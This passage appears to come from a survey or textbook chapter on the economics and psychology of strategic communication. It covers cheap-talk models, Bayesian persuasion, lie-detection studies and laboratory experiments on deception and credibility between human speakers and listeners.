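Against the greedier deceiver, she mostly triggers the punishment early and both lose. Small differences between settings deserve little weight because the paper gives the number of simulated games per setting as 50 in one place and 20 in another.

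Their other game is zero-sum, so whatever one player wins the other loses. Chance picks one of two payoff tables, which then stays in force for 12 rounds. In each round the speaker picks a row while the listener picks a column, and neither sees any payoffs until the end. The speaker may know which table is in force, but she never does, so his choice of row is her only clue. These are his payoffs:

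| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First table, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| First table, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Second table, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Second table, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A straightforward speaker plays top in the first table and bottom in the second, which earns him the most on average if the listener picks columns at random. A level-0 listener infers the table from his row and picks the column where she loses nothing. A level-1 speaker exploits this inference by starting with bottom when the first table is in force. She infers the second table and plays left, and he wins 4. The speaker's and listener's rewards differed by 7 points on average.

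A level-2 listener recognises the bluff, so she plays right while he is still playing bottom and wins 2 from him each time. Here it is the speaker who cannot model so deep an opponent. When Alon and colleagues gave him the behaviour check, he noticed that her choices were not typical of a level-0 listener and switched to *minimax*, the row whose worst outcome is least bad. In the first table that row is top. She answered with middle, and both ended with 0. The defence made the deceiver honest only because top is also the row a truthful speaker would play in this game.

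### False alarms and excessive suspicion

The listener's checks often reject harmless speakers. At any single check, a truly random speaker's payout will fall outside the permitted range by chance about one time in five with ω = 0.1, and about three times in five with ω = 0.3. The listener repeats the checks every round and never reinstates a model she has rejected, so the errors add up. Alon and colleagues found that the chance of wrongly breaking off with a random speaker stayed below one half when δ and ω were both 0.1, and came close to 1 at strict settings. They describe the mechanism as overly aggressive.

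In the table, the checks lower the listener's payoff by at least 0.1 per round with a random speaker and raise it by at most 0.1 with a deceiver. If deceivers are less common than random speakers, she would do better without the checks. (This doesn't count any deceivers who stay away because of the checks.) The payoff check also has an upper limit, so she may break off with a partner for being unexpectedly generous.

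Alon and colleagues suggest that an oversensitive alarm of this kind could explain paranoia, because it makes a listener suspicious without any elaborate theory of what others are plotting. Alon (2026) reports in *Theory-of-Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, a summary of his research, that excessive reasoning about other minds also leads to paranoid-like "overmentalisation". For instance, a listener who assumes every speaker is a level-1 planner would read a random speaker's generous first offer as bait. Deeper reasoning therefore protects her from clever speakers but makes her worse at recognising simple ones, unless her models still include them. Alon and colleagues suggest including all the lower levels for this reason, but they have not tested this.

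### How well people detect lies

The listener in these simulations cannot consider that someone might be deceiving her. People can, and much of the research on lie detection has tested whether they can spot a lie from the speaker's face, voice or hesitations, which they mostly cannot. *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents* (Oey, Schachner and Vul, 2022) reports that in Bond and DePaulo's 2006 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, people judged lies and truths with an average accuracy of 54%, when guessing would give about 50%. If a listener starts out thinking that a lie is as likely as the truth, and is right 54% of the time about both, then judging a statement to be a lie should raise her estimate that it is one only from 50% to 54%.

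Oey and colleagues add that such cues are weak and unreliable, though people still trust them. They designed a game that gives listeners better evidence. Both players can see the mix of red and blue marbles in a box. The speaker draws ten marbles, which the listener can't see, and reports how many were red. The listener then either accepts the report or challenges it as a lie.

In one version, the speaker gets a point for each red marble he reports and the listener gets a point for each blue one. If she challenges a lie, she gains 5 points and he loses 5. If she challenges a true report, both score as though she had accepted it, but she also loses 5 points. Another version rewards the speaker for blue marbles, which gives him a reason to report too few red ones.

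Each participant's goal was to win by as many points as possible. Suppose the speaker draws four red marbles and reports seven. He finishes the round 4 points ahead if the listener accepts the report and 10 behind if she challenges it. An honest report of four would leave him 2 behind if she accepted it, so lying gives him a better result on average if the chance of a challenge is below 43%. Reporting ten would gain him more if she accepted it, but that report is believable only with some boxes. Ten reds come up about once in nine draws from a box with 80% red marbles, but only about once in ten million from a box with 20%.

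The 212 students in the main experiment alternated between the two roles for 100 rounds. They believed they were playing another person, but their opponent was a computer. Oey and colleagues compared their lies with the predictions of four models:

- Everyone dislikes big lies and adds a little to the truth.
- Some people never lie, and the rest add a little to the truth.
- Speakers weigh their payoffs but expect listeners to challenge at random, so they tell the biggest lie available.
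- Speakers and listeners each predict what the other will do, reasoning to a limited depth.

Only the last of these predicts that lies will change with the mix of marbles in the box, and they did:

| Red marbles in the box | Average false report, speaker paid for red | Average false report, speaker paid for blue | Report listeners accepted most readily, speaker paid for red | Report listeners accepted most readily, speaker paid for blue |
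|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.80 | 3.64 | 2.52 | 5.36 |
| 50% | 5.48 | 5.00 | 3.61 | 6.64 |
| 80% | 6.33 | 5.52 | 4.59 | 7.05 |

The average false reports are estimates for a draw of exactly five red marbles. Some fall on the side of five that would not benefit the speaker, perhaps because the analysis counted every false report as a lie, including slips. People also lied more often when the truth was less favourable to them. When speakers gained from red marbles, each additional red marble in the draw reduced the odds of a lie by about a quarter.

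Listeners considered both plausibility and payoffs. The report they accepted most readily shifted by about three marbles against the speaker's interest. If they had judged reports only by probability, they would have most readily accepted reports of 2, 5 and 8 marbles in the three boxes, whichever colour paid the speaker.

Part of this shift may reflect the listener's own stakes rather than a belief that self-serving reports are less credible, because she also has more to lose by accepting one. When the speaker is paid for red, a listener who wants to win by the largest margin should challenge "eight" if she thinks the chance of a lie is above 24%, but should challenge "two" only if she thinks it is above 56%.

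The evidence about speakers is clearer. In a further experiment with 258 students, the speaker saw the whole box and the listener saw only part of it, so they could have different beliefs about the mix of marbles. The size of the lies was much more closely related to what the listener could see than to what the speaker knew. Speakers also lied more often when the listener could see a high share of red marbles and would therefore find a large number easier to believe.

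The students could hardly have picked up the computer's habits, because after the practice rounds they were never told whether a particular report was a lie. Learning those habits was a possible explanation in an earlier version of the game, where Oey and colleagues found that a model of a player with perfect knowledge of the computer's program predicted much the same behaviour as a model of a player reasoning about a rational opponent. Switching roles every round may still have encouraged people to think about the other side more than they usually would.

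### Cues or incentives

Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, asked directly about belief, so the answers did not depend on what the listener stood to gain or lose by making a challenge. As in the advice game, the speaker in their model gives some weight to the listener's reward and some to his own. They asked 77 adults to imagine that someone recommended a credit card, and to rate the card from 1 (much worse than others) to 7 (much better). The adviser was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and earned a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000.

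People trusted a recommendation less when the adviser stood to gain from it, and more when they thought he cared about them. Ratings of the card the stranger recommended fell below the neutral midpoint. The advice game would not predict this, because in that game "good" from an adviser who always says it leaves the listener's belief unchanged. Perhaps people take the bonus as a sign that the card is bad.

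The participants rated every bonus in turn, which made the study's purpose easy to guess. There was also no real card to check their answers against. So the experiment shows that people discount advice when they see a motive, but not whether they discount it by the right amount.

The case against judging a speaker by his manner is strong because it rests on a large body of research. The case for judging him by his incentives is more moderate. These experiments show that people use payoffs and motives, and that speakers plan their lies around listeners who do, but they don't measure how much this improves anyone's accuracy. Blair, Levine and Shaw (2010), cited by Oey and colleagues, provide some support for a gain in accuracy. They argued that people detect lies better when they can judge what is said in its context.

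A listener also cannot tell from incentives alone which of two advisers on the same commission is honest, and better data would not change this.

A listener who is openly suspicious may also learn less. In *A cognitive analysis of deception without lying*, Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues (2017) had people play a pirate who knows which of four treasure maps is genuine and must give a rival a true hint. In one experiment, the 76 adults often chose a misleading hint when they heard that the rival thought they were a teammate. When they heard that the rival thought they were an opponent, they chose uninformative hints more often. The effect did not appear in another experiment, where 120 students had to work out for themselves how suspicious the rival would be.

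## Free messages when interests partly conflict

In the advice game, the adviser was either fully honest or useless. He could send only two messages, and a small change in his commission could reverse his choice. Many conflicts of interest are milder. An engineer may want a town to spend a little more on flood defences than it should, but still want it to spend more beside a river than in a dry valley. Such a speaker has reason to share part of what he knows, even when messages are free and nobody can check them.

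### When both sides want the same thing

David Lewis studied the case of full agreement, using a story about Paul Revere from the American Revolution. A church sexton watches the British troops, who may stay put, set out by land or set out by sea. He can hang no lantern, one lantern or two. Revere sees the lanterns and either goes home or warns the countryside that the troops are coming by land or by sea. In a survey of research on such games, Blume, Lai and Lim present the story as a game in which the two men have the same preferences. Suppose that each gets 1 if Revere's action fits what the troops are doing and 0 otherwise, and that the three states are equally likely.

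In what Lewis called a *signalling system*, the sexton hangs a different number of lanterns in each state and Revere responds correctly to each, so both always get a payoff of 1. Three lantern displays can be matched one-to-one with three states in six ways, so there are six signalling systems, and "one if by land, two if by sea" works no better than the reverse.

Babbling is an equilibrium even here, as in every cheap-talk game. If the sexton hangs one lantern every night and Revere goes home whatever he sees, Revere is right one night in three. In another equilibrium, the sexton hangs no lantern when the troops stay put and chooses between one and two at random when they move. Revere learns whether the troops are coming but has to guess the route if they are, so he is right two thirds of the time. Shared interests remove the motive to lie, but the two men still have to settle on a code.

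### How a small bias limits what a speaker can say

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens between full agreement and outright conflict. Their model is the standard one for cheap talk, and researchers have since had learning algorithms and language models play it. In its best-known version, the state t is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. We can take it as the share of the flood budget that the town ought to spend. The engineer sees t and sends any message he likes, and the mayor then chooses an amount a. Their losses are

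listener's loss = (a − t)²

speaker's loss = (a − t − b)².

The mayor wants to spend t and the engineer wants her to spend t + b. His *bias*, b, is the distance between the action he wants and the action best for her. Both players know b, and we assume it is positive.

He cannot reveal t exactly in any equilibrium, however small b is. If she believes his number and b is 0.12, he will say 0.62 when the truth is 0.50 and get the spending he wants. If she expects this and subtracts 0.12, he does best to add 0.24. Whatever amount she subtracts, he gains by adding b more. So no fixed habit of exaggeration can last here, unlike that of the referee who added two points to every mark, which was harmless because it was fixed.

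Vague messages can remain credible because any lie would change the listener's response by a large amount. Suppose the engineer can only say "low" or "high", and the mayor responds by spending 0.13 or 0.63 respectively. If t is 0.10, he would like her to spend 0.22. Saying "high" would make her spend 0.63, which is much further from 0.22 than 0.13 is, so he truthfully says "low".

For this to work in every state, the scale has to split in the right places. In a partition equilibrium like this one, the listener's best response to each message is the midpoint of the interval it stands for. Let tᵢ be the boundary between two neighbouring intervals, which run from tᵢ₋₁ to tᵢ and from tᵢ to tᵢ₊₁. A speaker whose state is exactly tᵢ must be indifferent between the two messages. Otherwise, speakers just to one side of the boundary would also prefer the wrong message. He is indifferent when the action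 he wants lies halfway between the two midpoints:

tᵢ + b = ½ [ (tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2 + (tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/2 ].

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. The speaker is tempted to make high claims because they want high actions, so those claims must be vaguer for the listener to believe them.

This growth limits how many intervals can fit. If there are N of them and the first has length L, their lengths add up to NL + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. L has to be positive, so 2bN(N − 1) must be less than 1. The largest whole number that satisfies this is

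−½ + ½√(1 + 2/b), rounded up.

| Bias (b) | Most intervals possible | Shortest interval | Longest interval | Listener's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.083 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.035 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.003 |

If the speaker's bias is a quarter of the scale or more, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which messages carry no information. Even with a bias of one hundredth of the scale, the top quarter of the scale falls in a single interval, so the listener can't tell the values there apart.

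For the losses in the table, we can use a formula that Battaglini, Lai and colleagues, in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, apply to this model:

listener's average loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is what she would lose if the N intervals were equal. The second is the extra loss because they are not.

### What the speaker loses by exaggerating

When b is 0.12, the formula for the number of intervals gives 1.6, which rounds up to 2. The intervals are [0, 0.26] and [0.26, 1], and the mayor spends 0.13 if the engineer reports the first and 0.63 if he reports the second. An engineer whose state is exactly 0.26 wants her to spend 0.38, which is halfway between those two amounts, so he is indifferent between them, as required.

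| | Listener's average loss | Speaker's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.083 | 0.098 |
| Two-interval equilibrium | 0.035 | 0.050 |
| Full honesty, if he could be held to it | 0 | 0.014 |

His loss exceeds hers by b², or 0.0144, in every row. Because she allows for his motives correctly, her spending is right on average, at 0.50, whatever reporting rule he uses. His exaggeration cannot raise that average. It only makes her spending fit the state less well, which increases both their losses by the same amount.

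Before he sees the state, the engineer would willingly commit to full honesty, because that would cut his average loss from 0.050 to 0.014. Once he has seen it, he would break that promise, as the adviser would. If she believed his number, adding 0.12 to it would cut his loss from 0.0144 to zero in nearly every state. So both of them are limited to the messages "low" and "high".

Crawford and Sobel proved, under further assumptions, that both sides, before the speaker sees the state, prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. The listener also does better in that equilibrium as the two sides' preferences become more similar. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that partition equilibria exist, but supplied a correct proof of the same result.

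The theory determines how informative the speaker is, but not whether he is sincere. The engineer could say "more than 0.26", which is true, or he could name a random number above 0.26, which would nearly always be false. If the mayor knows which rule he is using, she learns the same thing either way.

### Committed speakers who still deceive

The engineer would choose full honesty if he could commit to a reporting rule, but other speakers would not. Suppose the adviser in the advice game cares only about his commission (a = 0). Without commitment, he calls every product "good" and sells nothing. If he could commit to full honesty, he would sell in the half of cases where the product is Good.

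He can do better by committing to say "good" about every Good product and half of the Bad ones. On hearing "good", the listener then puts the probability of Good at two thirds, where buying is worth exactly nothing to her. If she buys when she is indifferent, he sells 75% of the time. (If she needs a small gain before she buys, he can lie about slightly fewer than half of the Bad products and lose almost nothing.)

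No rule for choosing messages could make her buy more than three quarters of the time. By Bayes' rule, her beliefs after each message, weighted by how often she hears it, must average to her prior of one half. She buys only when her belief is at least two thirds, so if she bought more than three quarters of the time, the average would exceed ¾ × ⅔ = ½.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analysed this kind of commitment in general. In its example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge thinks 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. If the investigation were fully revealing, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60 of every 100 defendants, half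 of them innocent, despite knowing how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

The prosecutor in this model chooses which tests to run but never lies, because the law makes him report the results in full. An adviser could likewise choose a lenient test that every Good product and half of the Bad ones pass. His report that a product passed would be sincere, but the listener would earn nothing on average, the same as with no advice, because her gains from Good products and her losses from Bad ones would cancel out. Requiring honest reports therefore does little for a listener if the speaker can also choose what evidence to gather.

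Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the best rule depends on how the speaker's payoff varies with the listener's belief. If the payoff is a convex function of her belief (it curves upwards), more information always helps him on average, so he discloses everything. This is true of the engineer, who loses from any uncertainty the mayor has left. If the function is concave (it curves downwards), he prefers to disclose nothing. The adviser's payoff jumps from zero to the full commission when the listener's belief reaches two thirds. He gains nothing from raising her belief to a level below two thirds, because she still doesn't buy, or from raising it beyond two thirds.

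This also changes the result for the adviser with a = 0.5 and c = 1.5, who would have gladly promised to be honest. Honesty would earn him 1.0 per product, but committing to lie about half of the Bad products would earn him 1.125 and reduce her average payoff from 0.5 to zero.

A speaker's commitment may also be incomplete. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a central bank follows its official reporting rule with some probability, and otherwise releases whatever message the country's leader prefers. A firm that sees the message cannot tell which has happened. Suppose the adviser's rule binds him with probability 0.8, and he always says "good" when it doesn't. He then calls 20% of Bad products "good" regardless of the rule, so to keep the total share of Bad products he calls "good" at half, the rule can let him lie about only 37.5% of the Bad products it covers. If the rule binds him half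 of the time, it has to require complete honesty. In both cases he still sells 75% of the time and she still gains nothing. If it binds him less than half of the time, she never buys, whatever the rule.

People seem to grasp how commitment works. In the experiments that Frechette (2017) presented, speakers learned to exploit it, and they gave more information when the listener needed more convincing. Commitment made communication more informative when speakers could lie freely, and less informative when they could withhold facts but not misstate them. This fits the theory, because a speaker who cannot lie tends to reveal everything under pressure from a suspicious listener, and commitment lets him resist. Speakers gave less information than predicted when they could lie and more than predicted when they could not.

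### A second speaker

A listener who cannot make one speaker report honestly may be able to get the truth by consulting a second. Suppose the mayor consults two engineers who both know t exactly and both want her to overspend. She questions them separately and acts on the lower of their two numbers. If one engineer tells the truth, the other gains nothing by giving a higher number, because she will ignore it. Giving a lower number would reduce her spending, and he wants her to spend more. So honesty is an equilibrium, however large their biases are.

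Krishna and Morgan showed in 2001 that two perfectly informed speakers can fully reveal the state if they report at the same time, but not if one reports after hearing the other. In the mayor's case, the first engineer could say 0.55 when the truth is 0.50. The second also wants the mayor to spend more, so he would repeat the 0.55 instead of correcting it. Private agreements between the engineers would mislead her in the same way.

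If the speakers have opposite biases, using the lower number no longer deters lying, and the mayor has to make disagreement unattractive to both. Suppose one engineer wants 0.12 too much and says 0.70, while the other wants 0.12 too little and says 0.50. If the truth is 0.50, the first engineer has lied, and he gains from any spending between 0.50 and 0.74. If the truth is 0.70, the second has lied, and he gains from any spending between 0.46 and 0.70. To deter both, she has to spend at least 0.74 or at most 0.46, which is more than both reports or less than both. It is unclear why she would believe that such an amount was right. If the biases are large enough, the scale may not even include one.

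If the engineers observe t with some error, their reports will differ even when both are sincere, so disagreement no longer proves that anyone lied. Full revelation can't be expected in this case, but Ambrus and Lu showed in 2014 that some equilibria with imperfectly informed speakers come arbitrarily close to it.

*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows how a decision-maker can get honest reports from speakers, however large their conflicts of interest, when the state has more than one dimension. Suppose the mayor is deciding how large a hospital to build and where to put it. A builder wants it too large but doesn't care where it goes, and a landowner wants it too close to his land but doesn't care how large it is. She should ask the builder about the site and the landowner about the size. Each then has no reason to lie about the question he answers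 and no influence over the decision he would want to distort.

If each speaker is biased on both questions, she can still ask him about the combination of size and site that his bias doesn't affect. The method fails when the two biases point in the same direction, because both speakers then disagree with her about the same thing. Battaglini (1999), in a working version of the paper, states that with quadratic losses and simultaneous reports, the method requires the speakers' ideal points to be linearly independent, so that neither is a multiple of the other. How much a listener can learn therefore depends on how the speakers' interests differ, and she may learn more from two strongly biased speakers than from one with a mild bias.

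Laboratory experiments give this some support. In *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Lai, Lim and Wang (2015) tested a small version with two possible values on each of two dimensions. Listeners extracted more information from two speakers than from one, but participants followed the fully revealing equilibrium less closely when it depended on implausible beliefs about contradictory reports. In another experiment, Battaglini and colleagues found that two biased committee members improved a legislature's decisions, though they conveyed less information when their biases were more extreme.

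A second speaker was less useful when the listener did not know what either speaker wanted. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, Minozzi and Woon (2016) gave two speakers private information about their own preferences and had them report simultaneously on a one-dimensional state. The speakers consistently exaggerated, and did so more as the experiment went on.

### What people reveal in the laboratory

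Cai and Wang ran the best-known test of the theory with a single speaker at the University of California, Los Angeles (*Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, 2003; journal version 2006). The state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, each equally likely. The speaker saw it and either sent one of those numbers or had the computer pick one at random from a set he chose. The listener then chose an action from 1 to 9, earning 110 points if it matched the state and about 84 if it was off by two. The speaker's payoff worked the same way, except that his ideal action was the state plus a bias d.

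The participants, mostly undergraduates, switched roles at random and never met the same partner twice, so nobody could build a reputation. After each round, both players saw the true state. Cai and Wang used four biases. They measured how closely messages and actions followed the state by correlating each with the state. A correlation is 0 when two quantities are unrelated and 1 when they move together exactly.

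| Bias (d) | What the speaker reveals in the most informative equilibrium | State and message: predicted / actual | Message and action: predicted / actual | State and action: predicted / actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Everything | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.88 |
| 1.2 | Whether it is 1–3 or 5–9 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.83 |
| 2 | Whether it is 1 or more than 1 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.62 |
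| 4 | Nothing | 0 / 0.39 | 0 / 0.54 | 0 / 0.21 |

As the theory predicts, speakers conveyed less information when their interests differed more from the listeners'. But at biases of 1.2 or more, speakers revealed more than they would in any equilibrium, and listeners relied on messages more than they should. Economists call this *over-communication*.

Few messages were honest when the bias was 4. The message matched the state in only 29% of the 580 rounds, and it was 9 in 332 rounds. When the state was below 9, so that exaggeration was possible, the message was true about one time in six. Messages were still informative because people exaggerated in predictable ways. In state 1, for example, the most common message was 5, which is the state plus the bias. A listener who heard "5" should have expected an average state of about 3.3, compared with 5 without any information.

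Listeners did not use this information well. After hearing "5" they chose 4.3 on average, and after "9" they chose 6.6 when the average state was 6.0. With a bias of 4, listeners averaged 66 points and speakers 37. In the babbling equilibrium, where the listener ignores the message and always chooses 5, the predicted averages are 72 and 29. Over-communication therefore helped the speakers at the listeners' expense, although a well-informed listener could have earned about 77 from the same messages.

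Cai and Wang tested several possible causes of over-communication. It persisted when they reduced the penalty for mistakes and, in one version, let speakers send vague messages such as "1 or 3" directly. It also persisted when the speaker's own information was sometimes wrong, so deference to an expert who knows the truth is probably not the cause. In one session, 32 people played 31 rounds with a bias of 4, and their behaviour did not move towards equilibrium, though 31 rounds may be too few. In an experiment by Blume, DeJong, Kim and Sprinkle that Cai and Wang cite, players did become less gullible, but they had 60 rounds and saw a summary of how other pairs had behaved.

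### Why people over-communicate

One explanation is that people reason only a few steps ahead. The simplest speaker tells the truth, and the simplest listener believes him. A speaker one step up expects to be believed and adds his bias, while a listener one step up corrects for this. A speaker two steps up always says 9, and a listener who expects that ignores him. Cai and Wang assigned people to a type if at least about 60% of their choices fitted it. In the 31-round session, 2 of the 32 participants were truthful as speakers, 8 added the bias, 10 always said 9, 4 came closest to responding best to listeners' actual behaviour, and 8 fitted no type.

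Another explanation is that people predict each other correctly but choose imperfectly. Cai and Wang modelled this with a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which both players choose by the softmax rule from the general speaker model and each correctly anticipates the other's errors. A third possibility is that some speakers dislike lying.

The reasoning-steps account can fit the data closely, but the fit depends on what one assumes about the people who matched no type:

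| Account of the 31-round session (d = 4) | State and message | Message and action | State and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual behaviour | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Steps of reasoning; the rest are truthful or trusting half the time and random otherwise | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Steps of reasoning; the rest are truthful or trusting half the time and one step up otherwise | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

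Quantal response does not require this assumption and fits the correlations almost as well. But it predicts that speakers will earn about 24 points per round, when they actually earned 37. Cai and Wang describe their analysis of types as inconclusive.

A dislike of lying is harder to rule out. Lafky, Lai and Lim point out that most research has studied either preferences or limited reasoning, so it cannot show how much each contributes. In Cai and Wang's game, a speaker who always told the truth could expect about 23 points per round, against 46 for one who added his bias. But the two truthful speakers were also two of the three people who, as listeners, took messages at face value. A dislike of lying could explain why they told the truth, but not why they believed everyone else. At least in their case, limited reasoning seems the better explanation.

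Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found over-communication again in Taiwan. The same people came closer to equilibrium with three states than with five. This also suggests that people over-communicate partly because the game is difficult, since a dislike of lying should not depend much on the number of states.

*Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* reviews some 25 years of experiments. They provide good evidence that people reveal less as interests diverge, but little or no evidence that they divide the possible states into intervals. Instead, speakers add something to the true number. The experimental design may encourage this, since a participant who has to send a number can easily inflate it, while a person speaking freely could just say "fairly high".

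## When a free message can be taken at face value

In the advice game with a commission of 0.6, honest advice is an equilibrium, but so is the swapped code in which "bad" means Good and "good" means Bad. Both players earn the same under the swapped code as under honest advice, even though every message the adviser sends is false.

Sobel proves that in any cheap-talk game, if you relabel the messages of an equilibrium one for one and the listener relabels her responses to match, the result is another equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, point out that a job applicant could just as well say "swordfish" if her ability is high and "sauerkraut" if it is low, provided the employer knows the code. So a listener who knows only that she is in equilibrium cannot conclude that the speaker is sincere. She also needs some reason to start from what the words ordinarily mean.

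### Farrell's test for a new message

According to Farrell and Rabin, real listeners start with the usual meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Under this *rich-language assumption*, a speaker can always make himself understood, so communication fails only if the listener doesn't believe him.

Farrell (1993), in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games*, turned the idea into a test. A *neologism* is a message that nobody sends in the equilibrium under examination but whose literal meaning is clear. It says "my type is in K", where a speaker's type is what he privately knows and K is some set of types. The neologism is credible if

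- every type in K would do strictly better than in the equilibrium if the listener believed it, and
- no type outside K would do better if she believed it.

In other words, exactly the types it names want her to believe it. An equilibrium is *neologism-proof* if no credible neologism exists.

Suppose the adviser and the listener are babbling, so she never buys and both get nothing. He then says something new, "I have inspected this one and it really is Good." If she believes him, she buys. At a commission of 0.6, an adviser with a Good product gains 1.1 from the sale and one with a Bad product loses 0.4, so only an adviser with a Good product wants her to believe the sentence. The sentence is therefore credible, and babbling fails the test. At a commission of 1.5, an adviser with a Bad product also gains from the sale, by 0.5, so the sentence is not credible and babbling passes the test.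 The condition c ≤ 2a, which earlier made honest advice possible, now also gives a reason to expect it.

The test can also count against full disclosure. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, a consultant knows which of two jobs a firm needs done. If the firm hires him for the right job, he gets 2 and the firm gets 5. If it hires him for the wrong job, he gets 1 and it loses 2. It can also hire him as a manager who chooses the job himself, which gives each side 3. If he tells the firm which job it needs, it hires him for that job. A firm that knows nothing expects only 1.5 from guessing, so it would make him a manager. He therefore prefers to say "I won't tell you" whichever job is needed, and the firm has no reason to doubt what this means. Full disclosure remains an equilibrium only if the firm takes his refusal to mean that a particular one of the jobs is needed.

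### Does the test predict what people do?

Lai and Lim (2018), in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games*, tried this with 160 students in Hong Kong. The speaker was equally likely to be type s or type t. The listener earned 30 for matching her action to his type and 20 for a safe action, which was her best choice if she knew nothing about his type. In some sessions the speaker could only name a type. In others he could also say "I won't tell you".

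| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker's payoff if the listener learns his type | 20 for both types | 20 for both types |
| Speaker's payoff if she takes the safe action | 30 for both types | 50 for type s, 10 for type t |
| Is "I won't tell you" credible? | Yes | No |
| Truthful message and matching action, two messages available | 66% | 55% |
| Truthful message and matching action, three messages available | 21% | 39% |

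A credible refusal damaged honest communication far more than a non-credible one. Speakers also used refusals roughly as the theory suggests. In the first game both types refused 45% of the time, and in the second, type s refused 58% of the time and type t 31%. Still, type t had nothing to gain from refusing in the second game, so many type t speakers were not following the incentives that the test relies on. The samples were also small, with four independent groups of ten for each version. The fall from 55% to 39% was not statistically significant, but a real effect could easily go undetected with so few groups.

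A more basic objection is that some games, including the flood-defence game, have no neologism-proof equilibrium at all, as Farrell himself showed. With a bias of 0.12, the mayor spends 0.13 when the engineer says "low" and 0.63 when he says "high". Suppose he says instead, "The right share is above 0.59." If she believes him, she spends 0.80, the middle of that range. An engineer whose true figure is 0.59 wants her to spend 0.71, about halfway between 0.63 and 0.80, so he is indifferent between "high" and the new message. Only engineers with higher figures want her to believe the new message, so it is credible and the two-interval equilibrium is not neologism-proof.

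The new message could not come into regular use either. If it did, plain "high" would come only from engineers between 0.26 and 0.59, so the mayor would answer it with 0.43, and engineers a little below 0.59 would start claiming to be above it. A similar message breaks the babbling equilibrium, so the test rejects every equilibrium in this example and makes no prediction.

Rabin's 1990 notion of credible messages combines part of Farrell's test with *rationalizability*, which requires only that each player's choice is a best response to some defensible belief about the other. It therefore does not assume that the players have reached an equilibrium. Lai and Lim cite an experiment by Sopher and Zapater as support for Rabin's notion, though Farrell and Rabin had called the results of an earlier version mixed.

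Farrell's test also selects among outcomes without determining which words speakers use to reach them. The swapped code from the start of this section passes the test when the commission is 0.6, because no new sentence could give either kind of adviser more than he already gets. In *Meaningful Talk*, Streb and Torrens require information to pass through the literal meaning of the words, which excludes informative equilibria in which speakers use words against their ordinary sense.

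### Statements about what the speaker will do

A statement of intent raises a further problem, because the speaker can still change his mind after making it. Farrell and Rabin call a statement *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true and only then. They call it *self-committing* if, once she believes it, he does best to carry it out. "I'm off to the Italian place" has both properties when two friends want to eat together and don't care where. In a prisoner's dilemma, "I will cooperate" has neither, because the speaker wants the other player to cooperate whatever he himself plans to do, and he does better by defecting even if she believes him.

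In 1990 Robert Aumann described a game in which the two properties come apart. Two hunters each choose between stag, which takes both of them to catch, and rabbits. The speaker's payoff comes first:

| | Listener hunts stag | Listener hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Speaker hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

The speaker says, "I will hunt stag." The statement is self-committing because, if the listener believes him and hunts stag, he gets 9 by keeping his word and 8 by breaking it. But a speaker who intends to hunt rabbits would say the same thing, since he gets 8 if she believes him and 7 if she does not. Aumann concluded that she learns nothing from the statement about what he will do. She has reason to be careful, because hunting stag gives her a higher expected payoff only if she thinks the chance that he will hunt stag is above 7/8.

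Farrell and Rabin thought this argument was strong but suspected that talk would still help a good deal. Farrell had earlier suggested that whether it helps depends on when the speaker decides what to hunt. If he has already settled on rabbits, he is only trying to influence her choice to raise his own payoff. If he speaks first and decides afterwards, he has a reason to hunt stag because he thinks she probably believed him.

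Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested both views with students in Barcelona. One player in each pair wrote down an intended move, and then both moved. Players changed partners in each of the ten periods. With Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten, speakers announced the stag option in 89 of 90 rounds, and both players chose it in 86% of rounds, compared with 17% without messages. Versions with a smaller loss for a player who hunted stag alone gave much the same results.

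A possible explanation is that people felt bound by what they had written. Charness tested this with a prisoner's dilemma. 79% of speakers said they would cooperate, but only about one in ten of them did, and listeners rarely trusted them. In another version of the stag game, speakers had to record their move before writing the message. Messages then helped much less, and the results were not dramatically different from play without them, which fits Farrell's suggestion about timing.

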